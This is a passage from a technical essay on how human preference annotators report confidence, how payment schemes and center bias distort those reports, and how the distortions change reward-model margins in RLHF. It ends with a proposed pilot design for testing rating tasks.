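A labeling project can ask for confidence in a separate question. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), human annotators and a language model acting as a judge each gave a confidence score with every judgment. When the model gave its highest score, 5, it agreed with 97.0 percent of the human judgments that also had a 5, and with 66.7 percent of those with the lowest human confidence. When the model gave a 4, it agreed less with confident humans than with unconfident ones, and its agreement with the confident ones was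 no better than chance. Agreement with a model is also a poor measure of whether a human judgment is correct.

### Whether strength predicts agreement

In practice, raters could still be more confident when their preferences are stronger, since large differences are usually easier to see. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests this on HelpSteer3. The researchers took comparisons in which all raters but one preferred the same answer, and checked whether the remaining rater agreed. When the others' average preference strength was between 1 ("slightly better") and 1.5, the remaining rater agreed 96.35 percent of the time. Above 1.5, the remaining rater agreed in all 3,929 cases.

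The perfect agreement comes from how NVIDIA filtered the data. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the pair if these were more than two points apart. If two raters average more than 1.5 in favor of A, at least one chose 2 or 3. A third rater's vote for B would be -1 or lower, at least three points from that rating, so the filter would have removed the pair. Strong ratings may well be easier to reproduce, but this test can't show it. The researchers themselves say the test doesn't establish that strength labels are calibrated as confidence.

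*ResponseRank* (2025) offers a less direct comparison on MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judged each pair and marked their preference as clear or slight. When the researchers used agreement among the raters to tell strong preferences from weak ones, their reward models gained 3.0 percentage points on a standard benchmark. When they used the raters' own labels instead, the gain was 0.6 points, which chance could easily explain. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to noise in the labels and to their method, which can learn from a rater's pairs only if the labels differ.

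Part of that noise comes from people using the same scale differently. In a study of image aesthetics, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some annotators never declared a tie, while others declared one in up to 25.7 percent of comparisons. Among annotators who scored single images from 1 to 5, the share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 percent.

Whole groups of raters can differ as well. In HelpSteer3, ratings of English-language general, science and coding tasks cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while ratings of multilingual tasks cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which supplied the first group of raters, may have trained them to give stronger judgments than Translated, which supplied the second, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from an older collection. Neither explanation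 fits all of their data. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2, whose ratings cluster around zero, and the coding prompts came from the same old collection as the multilingual ones. "Slightly better" therefore can't safely be treated as the same probability in different subsets.

Many projects avoid these problems by discarding or ignoring the information. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) told annotators to choose "slightly better" for pairs that differed only marginally, for instance in punctuation. About 18 percent of preferences were of this kind, but the researchers treated them like any other preference in training. Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs rated "better" or "significantly better". NVIDIA dropped the 22 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs whose average rating rounded to zero, which Wang and colleagues call "low-confidence preferences". They inferred the low confidence from disagreement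 between raters, none of whom had reported their confidence. A confidence rating would help most on close comparisons, which these projects discard or treat like any others.

### What raters earn

Published pay rates vary widely. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid people recruited on Prolific 14 dollars an hour for a task of about half an hour. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* paid one cent per comparison. At that rate, a worker who spends a minute on each comparison earns 60 cents an hour, and would have to finish one every 2.6 seconds to earn 14 dollars an hour. *AlpacaFarm* had its annotators qualify on 25 examples, which it paid for at the same rate as the main work.

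All three projects pay raters for their time or for each finished item, so a rater earns the same for choosing "much better" as for choosing "slightly better". None of the projects uses a proper scoring rule to set pay.

Pay per item rewards speed, so it gives raters a reason to choose answers that take fewer steps to enter. In *TasteRoute*, an annotator who prefers one video has to name up to two factors and rate how strong the preference is, while one who selects "no preference" only has to name the factors. If a project with this form paid per item, raters would earn slightly more per hour by selecting "no preference". NVIDIA asked HelpSteer3 raters to write a justification of 10 to 50 words for every choice, which makes each rating slower but doesn't make a strong preference more work than a weak one.

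### What the checks reward

Raters also respond to the risk of losing pay or work. The one-cent project accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95 percent on earlier tasks. Employers on Mechanical Turk can reject work, so a worker near that cutoff has a reason to give answers that nobody will question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or abnormal behavior. Attention checks encourage raters to read the task but don't affect how they report doubt.

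Wang and colleagues had three to five people rate each HelpSteer2 pair and applied the same filter as for HelpSteer3, which removed 10 percent of the pairs. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives large disagreements more weight, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.489 before filtering to 0.843 afterward. Dropping the pairs with an average rating of zero raised it to 0.878. For HelpSteer3, kappa was 0.890 after similar filtering.

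We can learn little about the raters from the filtered figures. If three people chose among the six steps at random, their ratings would pass the filter 28 percent of the time, and agreement among the ratings that passed would be about 0.8. With five raters, the filter can't remove anything, because at least three must be on the same side, and ratings on the same side are never more than two points apart. The unfiltered figure of 0.489 is the better estimate of how much the raters agreed, and it shows that they weren't guessing.

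Wang and colleagues describe these filters as a way of cleaning data, not as a rule for pay. However, they also credit the high agreement in HelpSteer3 partly to quality control that weeded out "under-performing annotators". If a company judges performance by agreement, the rater has to think about the other raters' votes. Suppose that she believes A is better (2 points). She expects the others to agree with a probability of 70 percent, and to rate B better (-2 points) with a probability of 30 percent. If the company penalizes the squared distance from their ratings, her average penalty is

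- 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 for the honest answer, "better"
- 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4 for "slightly better".

She does best by understating her preference. A rater with unusual taste has a stronger reason to report the opposite preference, as with the agreement bonuses discussed earlier.

Known-answer items can push ratings in either direction, depending on the payment. If every right answer earns five cents and a wrong one costs one cent per step of strength, raters should always say "slightly better", because a stronger rating can only lose them money. If a right answer also earns one extra cent per step, anyone who is 51 percent sure should say "much better". To make raters use all three steps, the penalties have to grow faster than the rewards. For example, right answers could earn 1, 2 or 3 cents and wrong ones cost 1, 3 or 9. A rater who wants the highest average payment then moves from "slightly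 better" to "better" at a confidence of 67 percent, and to "much better" at 86 percent. Under this scheme, however, the words measure confidence, even if the instructions define them as measures of strength.

### Whether raters have a stable preference to report

An honest report is only useful if the rater has something definite to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often don't. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others have relevant views but form a judgment on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

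The evidence comes from two datasets with 100-point scales, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, one annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which an annotator scored identical answers from the same model at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 cases the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, and that in 14 the annotator had probably weighed competing considerations differently each time. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

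The researchers selected these cases for their large differences, so the cases show that such instability exists but not how common it is. The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they had rated. But the researchers matched those pairs by how similar the prompts were, so the answers could differ. Of the 136 conflicting pairs they examined more closely, only 65 had the same answer. A rater who scored a greeting at 50 and then at 100 may also have been unsure what the numbers meant. That problem disappears when raters choose between two answers.

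PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers looked at three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 70.8 percent of cases, a person's two harm ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7 percent they were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

The paper's appendix supports the claim that removing the less consistent half of raters changes the majority's harm label for 11.3 percent of prompts, which is lower than the paper's best-known figure of 18.6 percent. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms and took the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, or 11.3 percent, and drawing only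 from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The published figure probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent.

The paper's abstract also states that the filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points. In the appendix, 13.19 points is the gap between the two halves of raters, with the more consistent half seeing more harm. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points, half that gap.

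The measure behind both figures is also a doubtful test of inconsistency. It compares the spread of a person's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as child harm or privacy, with the spread of randomly chosen ratings by the same person. Someone who calls everything about child harm dangerous and everything about privacy harmless therefore counts as very consistent. Someone who separates harmless from dangerous requests within each theme counts as less consistent, though they may be reading more carefully. Li and colleagues built the dataset to include both kinds of request, and aimed to draw 64 percent of prompts from the three middle levels of an 11-level harm scale. Labels for such borderline prompts change easily, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary data.

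Agreement between raters depends heavily on the material. Nine people scored 300 responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. But when human annotators compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), they gave exactly the same answer only 44 percent of the time. They preferred opposite sides in only 10 percent of cases, which suggests that they mostly disagreed about when to call a tie.

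Two people with firm preferences can still disagree, so it is easier to judge whether a preference is stable when the same person rates the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First rating | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
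| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These shares can be turned into probabilities. Suppose that on each occasion a person independently picks their usual favorite with probability p. The two choices match with probability

p² + (1 - p)²,

which equals 0.68 when p = 0.8. On this simple model, people would pick their usual favorite about eight times out of ten. The corresponding figures are 71 percent for "slightly better" and 85 percent for "much better". They are a little too low if some people chose "about the same" the second time, which counts as a change here, and too high if people remembered their first answers.

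Stronger preferences were more stable, as expected, but the difference was 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, and the data came from only ten people. Even among "much better" ratings, a quarter of the preferences changed within three days. A participant who had claimed to be 99 percent sure of making the same choices again would have been badly overconfident, even if the claim was sincere.

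## What distorted confidence does to a reward model

A false confidence rating affects the trained AI by changing the reward margin between two answers. If a project uses ratings as soft labels, it can work out how far a false rating moves the margin with a short calculation. Some distortions, but not all, reverse the ranking of the answers.

### From the average label to the margin

The soft label of 0.8 in the medicine example has a best margin of 1.39. To find the best margin for any soft label q, we write m for the margin between answers A and B, and P for the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers A.

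With respect to m, the soft-label loss (called cross-entropy) has a slope of P - q. Training therefore widens the margin while P is below q and narrows it when P is above q. The loss is lowest at P = q, which means

m = log(q/(1 - q)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The best margin is thus the logarithm of the odds that the rater reported.

If n raters label the same pair, their slopes add up to n times the difference between P and the average label. Only the average matters, so labels of 0.6 and 1 have the same effect as two labels of 0.8.

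This makes the Pittsburgh estimates of center bias easy to apply. Danz and colleagues use the formula q = (1 - α)p + α/2. Among people who saw the payoff numbers, the pull α was 0.149 for a true probability p of 70 percent and 0.289 for 80 percent. The formula predicts individual reports badly, but only the average report affects the reward model. The last two columns show the factor by which training multiplies the AI's odds of giving A rather than B, with a penalty weight β of 0.5.

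| True probability | Average report | Margin if honest | Margin with center bias | Change in odds if honest | Change in odds with center bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.670 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 5.4 times | 4.1 times |
| 0.80 | 0.713 | 1.39 | 0.91 | 16 times | 6.2 times |

These figures are based on laboratory estimates, which may not hold for raters. The participants in Pittsburgh knew the true probability and saw their chances of winning on the screen. Raters must form their own beliefs, and most projects pay them no bonus for confidence. With the α of 0.034 estimated for people who saw no payoff numbers, a true probability of 0.80 gives a margin of 1.32, close to what an honest report would give.

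Careless raters can produce the same shrinkage without any confidence ratings. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* describes a rater who judges a pair properly with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. This rater chooses A with probability θp + (1 - θ)/2, which is the center-bias formula with α = 1 - θ. Raters who guess on 29 percent of pairs and otherwise choose A 80 percent of the time also produce a margin of 0.91. So you can't tell from a small margin whether raters hedged or stopped paying attention.

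Exaggerating confidence moves the margin more than understating it by the same amount. If the true probability is 0.80, a report of 0.70 lowers the margin by 0.54, while a report of 0.90 raises it by 0.81. With β = 0.5, the exaggerated report raises A's likelihood relative to B's by a factor of 81 instead of 16.

### When all margins shrink together

Equal shrinkage of all margins is nearly harmless. Under the objective that most RLHF projects use, the ideal trained model gives answer y to a prompt with a probability proportional to

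π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving that answer and r(y) is its score. Suppose that distorted ratings multiply every score by two thirds. The exponent becomes (2/3)r(y)/β, which equals r(y)/(1.5β). The result is the same as training on honest scores with a penalty 1.5 times as strong. The AI stays closer to its starting point, but the order of the scores doesn't change. A project that tries several values of β and keeps the best one would correct this without noticing it, while a project that copies β from earlier work would train its AI too timidly.

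Center bias shrinks large margins by a greater proportion than small ones, even if every rater has the same α. With α = 0.2, a pair with a true probability of 0.60 keeps 80 percent of its honest margin, a pair at 0.95 keeps 62 percent, and a pair at 0.99 keeps 46 percent. The clearest differences, such as the one between a safe dose and a dangerous one, lose the most, and no single change to β can restore every margin.

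Shrinkage can also differ by topic. If a project sends its medical prompts to pharmacists who state their confidence cautiously and its poetry prompts to bolder raters, the medical margins will be too small. The AI then learns less from the pharmacists than from the poetry raters, even if the reward model ranks every medical answer correctly. This happens because the ideal model's formula applies to each prompt separately, so smaller medical margins act like a stronger penalty on medical prompts alone.

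### When caution reverses a ranking

Unequal caution can put answers in the wrong order. Suppose that three answers to one prompt have these labels:

- A beats B with a true probability of 0.80, but a cautious rater with α = 0.4 reports 0.68.
- C beats B with a true probability of 0.75, and an honest rater reports 0.75.

The true margins over B are 1.39 for A and 1.10 for C, so A should score higher. The reported margins are 0.75 for A and 1.10 for C, so the reward model ranks C first. With β = 0.5, training on honest labels would multiply the odds of A over C by 1.8. Training on the distorted labels instead doubles the odds of C over A.

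The error arises because nobody compared A with C, so the reward model had to infer their order from two raters who use the scale differently. The cautious rater's center bias can't reverse a direct comparison, because it can't move a report to the other side of 50 percent. If both raters had labeled both pairs, the average labels would have been 0.74 for A and 0.70 for C, and A would have come first.

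With enough raters assigned to pairs at random, differences in caution average out. They do more harm when cautious and bold raters see different kinds of pairs. If cautious raters mostly see pairs in which the better answer has better sources, and bold raters mostly see pairs in which the better answer is friendlier, the reward model will learn to value friendliness too highly compared with good sources.

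Equal caution can also reverse a ranking when some answers are linked only through a chain of comparisons. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.80, B beats D with probability 0.80, and C beats D with probability 0.95. A's true score is 2.77 above D's and C's is 2.94 above D's, so C is best. If every rater has α = 0.2, A's margin over D shrinks to 2.09 and C's shrinks to 1.82. A now ranks above C because center bias compresses one large margin more than two moderate ones.

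### Whether a distorted rating is better than none

Bare choices don't have this bias if raters are attentive and represent the population, but they are noisy. When 80 percent of people prefer A, the share of n random raters who choose A has an expected squared error of 0.16/n. The Pittsburgh average for a true probability of 0.80 is 0.087 too low, which gives a squared error of 0.0075 for any number of raters. The two errors are equal at about 21 raters. With three raters per pair, distorted ratings would still estimate the share much better than bare choices.

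This comparison favors confidence ratings because it assumes that honest raters would know the true share, and it ignores the scatter in their reports. It also considers each pair in isolation, whereas a reward model learns from thousands of related pairs. The noise in bare choices averages out across those pairs, but a shared bias doesn't. Confidence ratings are therefore most valuable to projects with little data, while a small but consistent bias is a greater risk for large projects. The proof by Liu and colleagues that finer labels help with limited data assumes unbiased labels, so it doesn't show when the benefit of finer labels outweighs the harm from real raters' bias.

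### Confidence as a required gap

Many developers keep 1 as the training target and use the extra rating elsewhere in the loss. In most of their experiments, that rating measures how much better one answer is than the other, but a project could use confidence ratings in the same formulas.

For *Llama 2*, Meta required a larger score gap for stronger preferences. The loss is

loss = -log[1/(1 + exp(-(m - k)))],

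where k is the required gap. According to Afsharrad and colleagues, one version set k to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest step.

With a required gap, margins no longer match probabilities, even if every rater is honest. Suppose 80 percent of raters choose A, 20 percent choose B, and all use the strongest step. Minimizing the average loss gives a margin of 4.10. Without the required gap, that margin would mean that 98 percent of people prefer A. If all raters hedge and choose one step lower, the margin falls to 3.11. Exaggeration matters more when opinion is nearly even. With 55 percent choosing A, the margin is 0.37 if everyone says "slightly better" and 1.55 if everyone says "significantly better".

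Experiments have found modest gains from required gaps. In *Llama 2*, the gap made the reward model more accurate on pairs with clearer differences, and a larger gap helped more. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 rate the strength of preferences in a public dataset. Using these ratings as required gaps raised the reward model's accuracy on the dataset's test set from 60.8 to 61.7 percent. Because all the ratings came from GPT-4, the experiment doesn't show what happens when hundreds of people use the steps differently.

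### Confidence as a weight

A project can also multiply each example's loss by a weight, so that confident choices count more. The best predicted probability that A is preferred is then A's share of the total weight. Halving every rater's weight leaves this share unchanged and only slows training. But if five cautious raters choose A with a weight of 1 and five bold raters choose B with a weight of 3, A gets only a quarter of the total weight. The reward model then learns a margin of 1.10 in favor of B, although the raters are evenly split.

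A natural weight for the chosen answer is 2q - 1, which runs from 0 for a guess to 1 for certainty. Center bias with the same α for everyone multiplies all of these weights by 1 - α, so it does no harm. In the Pittsburgh estimates, however, the pull is stronger at 80 percent than at 70. An honest 80 should count 1.5 times as much as an honest 70, but after center bias it counts only 1.25 times.

Wang and colleagues on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 team compared two ways of using preference strength to train a reward model, as a weight on the loss and as a required gap between the two answers' scores. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,766 pairs, with preference strength rated 1, 2 or 3. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons in which the reward model should score the better answer higher, the ordinary loss and the required gap both scored 91.5 percent, and the weighted loss scored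 92.7. When the team started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness, the ordinary loss scored 92.7 percent, the required gap 93.0 and the weighted loss 93.7. Weighting did best both times, but the differences are small. The team had also already removed pairs on which raters strongly disagreed, which would have removed some of the conflicts in which a bold rater outweighs a cautious one.

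### Confidence as a filter

The crudest way to use confidence ratings is to drop items below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 75 percent, an honest rater's pairs stay in the data if the rater is at least 75 percent sure. A cautious rater with α = 0.4 has to be 92 percent sure before reporting 75, so the filter removes much of this rater's useful work and, with it, their distinctive taste or expertise. Guesses from raters who exaggerate stay in the data, and the reward model is trained on them as if they were certain.

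Keeping a fixed share of the most confident pairs avoids part of the problem. If all raters overstate or understate their confidence in the same way, the pairs stay in the same order and the project keeps the same ones. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* selected pairs this way, using a small language model's confidence instead of human ratings. A larger model scored 67.7 percent on the paper's accuracy measure after training on the most confident 30 percent of pairs, and 65.9 percent after training on all of them. One model produced all of the confidence scores, so there were no differences in caution between raters.

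Filtering can be too selective. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, sorted preference pairs by estimated strength and trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data. The model trained on the strongest preferences was not the best. Its training loss fell quickly while its loss on new data rose, a sign of overfitting. Keeping only near-certain pairs also removes the close comparisons that would teach the reward model that some differences are small.

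### Comparing the uses on the same data

Afsharrad and colleagues compared a required gap, a weight and soft labels with a fourth method, which learns thresholds that divide the possible margins into verbal steps instead of fixing a number for each step in advance. For example, a margin between two thresholds might correspond to "slightly better", and the next range to "better". They trained three base models on each of NVIDIA's two datasets. The table shows the models' average RewardBench scores in percent. For the fourth method, it uses the version with thresholds symmetric around zero.

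| Dataset and base model | Required gap | Weight | Soft label | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

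Learned thresholds did best in three of the six rows. Soft labels came last in four rows but first in one, so the three simpler methods don't rank consistently.

Learned thresholds should be able to correct for a habit that all raters share. If everyone says "better" when they mean "much better", the threshold for "much better" moves up, and the margins can stay the same. But one set of thresholds can't fit both cautious and bold raters.

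The researchers' noise test doesn't resolve this. In one version, they moved each affected label one step up or down at random, with equal probability, though they call this a "systematic shift" and describe it as a model of raters who consistently over- or underestimate strength. Even when they did this to every label, the RewardBench average was 84.6 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for clean data. Such noise mostly cancels out, and it never turns a preference for A into a preference for B. A test of center bias would need to move strong labels toward the middle, and a test of unequal caution would need to move some raters' labels more than others'. When the researchers replaced labels with completely random ones, the average fell to 80.4 percent with a quarter of the labels replaced and to 75.7 percent with half.

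They also report that when their method ranked two answers wrongly, it did so by an average of 0.50 points, compared with 3.83 for the ordinary loss. Part of this difference may come from the scale of the scores. Their method penalizes large thresholds, which also keeps the scores small, and shrinking every score would reduce the average error without correcting any rankings. The drop in wrong rankings from 433 to 282 is better evidence of improvement because it doesn't depend on the scale.

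### Training on individual people's probabilities

The most direct test of probabilities stated by human labelers comes from image classification. For *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) recruited 248 people on Prolific to label 1,000 small photographs, most of them chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Participants gave the most likely of ten categories and its probability, an optional second category and its probability, and any categories they considered impossible. The researchers turned each response into a soft label and compared these labels with an older set in which about 51 people per image had each picked one category.

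They trained three kinds of image classifier and changed the labels of only 900 training images. Soft labels from about six people per image worked about as well as single choices from 51. When training used one randomly drawn person's label at a time, the cross-entropy on new images (lower is better) was 1.28 with the soft labels and 1.29 with the single choices. With only one annotator per image, the soft labels had a clear advantage. Classifiers trained on them had a loss of 12.6 on images altered to fool them, compared with 19.2 for those trained on single choices.

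Hiring fewer people did not save time, because a full response took a median of 32 seconds and a single choice took 1.8. Six soft labels therefore took 192 seconds per image, while 51 choices took 92. Collins and colleagues estimate that asking six people for only the most likely category and its probability would take 77 seconds. Classifiers trained on only those answers had a cross-entropy of 1.32, within the margin of error of the others.

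The exact probabilities seem to have contributed little. When the researchers divided the weight equally between a person's top two categories, the cross-entropy was 1.30, compared with 1.29 when they used the stated probabilities for those two categories. The 95 percent confidence intervals extended at least 0.06 on each side. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from learning which categories people found plausible. In a comparison between two AI answers, both options are already known and only the number can add information, so a distorted number could matter much more than it did for the photographs.

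Collins and colleagues warn that "50%" may mean different things to different annotators, and that this is a bigger problem when very few people label each image. All participants received the same offer of $8 an hour, or $9 with a bonus, so the experiment can't show how payment affected the probabilities they gave.

### Estimating strength without asking for it

Developers can avoid distorted confidence reports by estimating the strength of a preference from other data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same human choices in different random orders. For each pair of answers, they averaged the ten margins, where a margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the rejected answer scored higher. To check these estimates, they compared the human labels with GPT-4's preferences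 in groups of 500 pairs, arranged by margin. The labels agreed with GPT-4 for 95.6 percent of pairs in the group with the largest margins, 54.4 percent in the group closest to zero, and 16.4 percent in the group with the most negative margins.

They then converted each average margin into a probability and used it as a soft label for a new reward model. By the formula above, the best margin for such a label is the average margin. The new model therefore learns from the consensus of the old ones, and raters' caution about stating confidence can't affect it. But the old models learned from human choices, so they pass on any mistake that raters shared. The method might also treat an unusual but sincere preference as a labeling error.

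*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) takes its soft labels from disagreement among several annotators. It compares training on these labels with training on the majority's choice, and with models that predict both a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's score. Such labels require several raters per comparison, but the raters don't have to state probabilities.

*ResponseRank* uses the order of a signal instead of its size. The signal can be response time, since people often decide faster when they have a strong preference. The method sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger margins to the faster ones. Suppose a rater decided pair 1 faster than pair 2, and m₁ and m₂ are the margins in favor of the chosen answers. Training then maximizes the logarithm of

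exp(m₁)/(exp(m₁) + exp(m₂) + 1) × exp(m₂)/(exp(m₂) + 1).

The first fraction grows when m₁ is larger than m₂. The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison, ranked last with a margin of zero, which pushes both real margins above zero. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

This approach suits confidence ratings because it compares each rater only with themselves. The cautious rater who reports 68 for a belief of 80 would report 65 for a belief of 75, so the order stays the same. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller proved that risk-averse people also preserve the order of their beliefs under ordinary scoring rules. But the method can't recover an order from reports that are all exactly 50 percent, and it needs several comparisons from each rater.

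In simulations where each artificial rater worked at a different speed, the method matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83 percent of the data. When the researchers ranked all raters' comparisons together, it did only slightly better than the ordinary model. Real response times from the MultiPref dataset worked poorly, but its 227 crowdworkers also had to rate the strength of their preferences and explain their choices, which may have hidden any link between speed and preference. When the method used agreement among raters as the signal, it matched the ordinary model's final benchmark score with about 30 percent fewer pairs. The workers' own strength labels helped much less, but they had only two levels, so finer confidence ratings might help more.

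### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have varied how raters are paid for reporting their confidence and then tested the reward models trained on their labels. Studies of payment examine only the raters' reports, and studies of training use labels collected under a single payment scheme.

Two papers come close. *How Humans Help LLMs* analyzes bonus contracts for preference annotators in a mathematical model and illustrates the model with real annotation data. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* paid 90 people on Prolific, but offered them all the same bonus for answering the known-answer items correctly. It varied only how easy these items were to recognize, asked for choices without confidence ratings, and trained no reward model on the answers.

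The second paper suggests why this evidence is scarce. AI companies mix annotations from many people and from other models, so the finished AI's performance is weak evidence about any one annotator's work. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups under different payment rules and training a separate reward model on each group's labels. The test should include answers that no rater compared directly, since those are the cases where unequal caution can reverse a ranking.

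## How to test a rating task and correct its reports

Project staff can learn how their raters will respond to a bonus by running a pilot that pays everyone by the same rule and varies only what raters know about the rule. They can't predict this response from published experiments, because reports depend on the people, the items and the rating screen.

### A pilot with three groups

Suppose a project wants to pay for confidence with the binarized scoring rule. It randomly assigns raters to three versions of the instructions:

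- The numbers group sees the chance of winning the prize for every possible report.
- The description group reads how two random numbers decide who wins, but sees no chances.
- The statement group reads only that accurate reports give the best chance of winning.

The project should tell raters that honest reporting is in their interest only if that is true. If the project also pays an accuracy bonus on the same item, a cautious rater can do better by reporting a confidence that differs from her own, so the project should drop either that bonus or the statement. A fourth group paid a flat fee would show whether the confidence bonus is worth paying.

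The project should test raters' understanding of the probability scale before it describes the payment. Burdea and Woon did this by asking all participants the same five questions, and a third got at least one question wrong twice. Such people will make errors however they are paid. The project should also count the raters who quit. If raters who find the numbers confusing quit, the results from those who remain will make the payment method look better than it is.

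| Measure | Calculation | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Average distance between report and known probability | Larger in the numbers group than in the statement group |
| Shift toward the center | How much closer to 50 the reports are than the known probabilities, on average | Grows as raters learn more about the payment |
| Exact 50s | Share of 50 percent answers on items with other known probabilities | More common than under a flat fee |
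| Time | Median seconds per rating | Longer, with no gain in accuracy |
| Comprehension | Share of raters who answer questions about the scale and the payment correctly | Large errors even among raters who pass |

Careless answers increase the error in both directions, while hedging also increases the shift, so the project needs to measure both the error and the shift. Lehmann had planned to collect most of these data in the replication that ended with eight participants.

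The Pittsburgh results suggest how many raters a pilot needs. With about 60 people per group, the false-report rates of 52.8 and 20.3 percent had standard errors of 4.8 and 4.1 points. A pilot of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 18 points, but would usually miss one of 10 points. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference requires about 190 raters per group. Adding items helps less than adding raters, because people who distort one report tend to distort others. The 360 reports behind the 52.8 percent rate were only as informative as about 110 independent ones.

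Before the pilot, the project should decide how large a shift it can accept, such as 3 points at a known probability of 80 percent. If the numbers group's reports are closer to the center than the statement group's by clearly more than that, the project should not use the payment for long-term work. Hiding the numbers won't help for long, since raters can learn from their pay what different reports earn. For a single short task, the project could keep the payment and show only the statement. In either case, it should reject a bonus if errors are as large as under a flat fee. A small pilot with no visible difference doesn't show that the shift is acceptable, because the confidence interval may still extend past the limit.

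The project can also test Danz and colleagues' other condition, that most people choose the best payoff when they choose directly. The best row in their list beat the rows next to it by only one percentage point, so the project learns more by comparing how many raters choose rows that are too equal with how many choose rows that are too lopsided than by counting how many choose the best row.

### Items with known probabilities

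Items with stated chances are the easiest to make. For example, raters see a jar of 100 marbles, 80 of them red, and report how likely a random draw is to be red. The answer is exactly 80%, but raters only have to copy it, whereas in real work they must form a judgment. In Ouagadougou, the same people distorted their reports more when the probabilities were harder to work out. Lehmann's lottery questions required some arithmetic, which makes it harder to tell hedging from miscalculation. Chan and colleagues showed raters a grid of black and white squares for a quarter of a second. This is closer to labeling, because raters have to judge the share of white squares by eye and the true share is still known.

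Pairs of AI answers that a large panel has already judged are closer still. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen raters preferred answer A, the chance that another rater from the same population prefers it is about 80 percent, with a standard error of 4 points. Twenty such pairs require 2,000 votes. Existing data seldom help, because most preference datasets have too few raters per item to give reliable probabilities, according to *Judging with Confidence* (2025). Even with ten votes per pair, the standard error is 13 points when the true share is 80 percent.

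A project that searches a larger collection for pairs with shares near 80 percent should use half of each panel to choose the pairs and the other half to measure the shares. Otherwise it will pick some pairs whose shares were high by luck, which will make honest raters look too cautious.

The panel's share can also differ from what the rater believes. A rater who reports 65 for a pair with 80 percent agreement may be hedging, or may honestly expect less agreement. The pilot can still compare the three groups, because random assignment makes honest misjudgments about equally common in each, so differences between the groups come from what raters know about the payment. But when the project corrects an individual rater's reports, it can't tell hedging from misjudgment.

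Reward models are a cheaper substitute for a panel. *How Humans Help LLMs* takes preference probabilities from such models and corrects them by histogram binning, which groups pairs with similar predictions and replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its group. The corrected figure may still be wrong for a particular pair, because a group that averages 80 percent can contain pairs at 60 and at 95.

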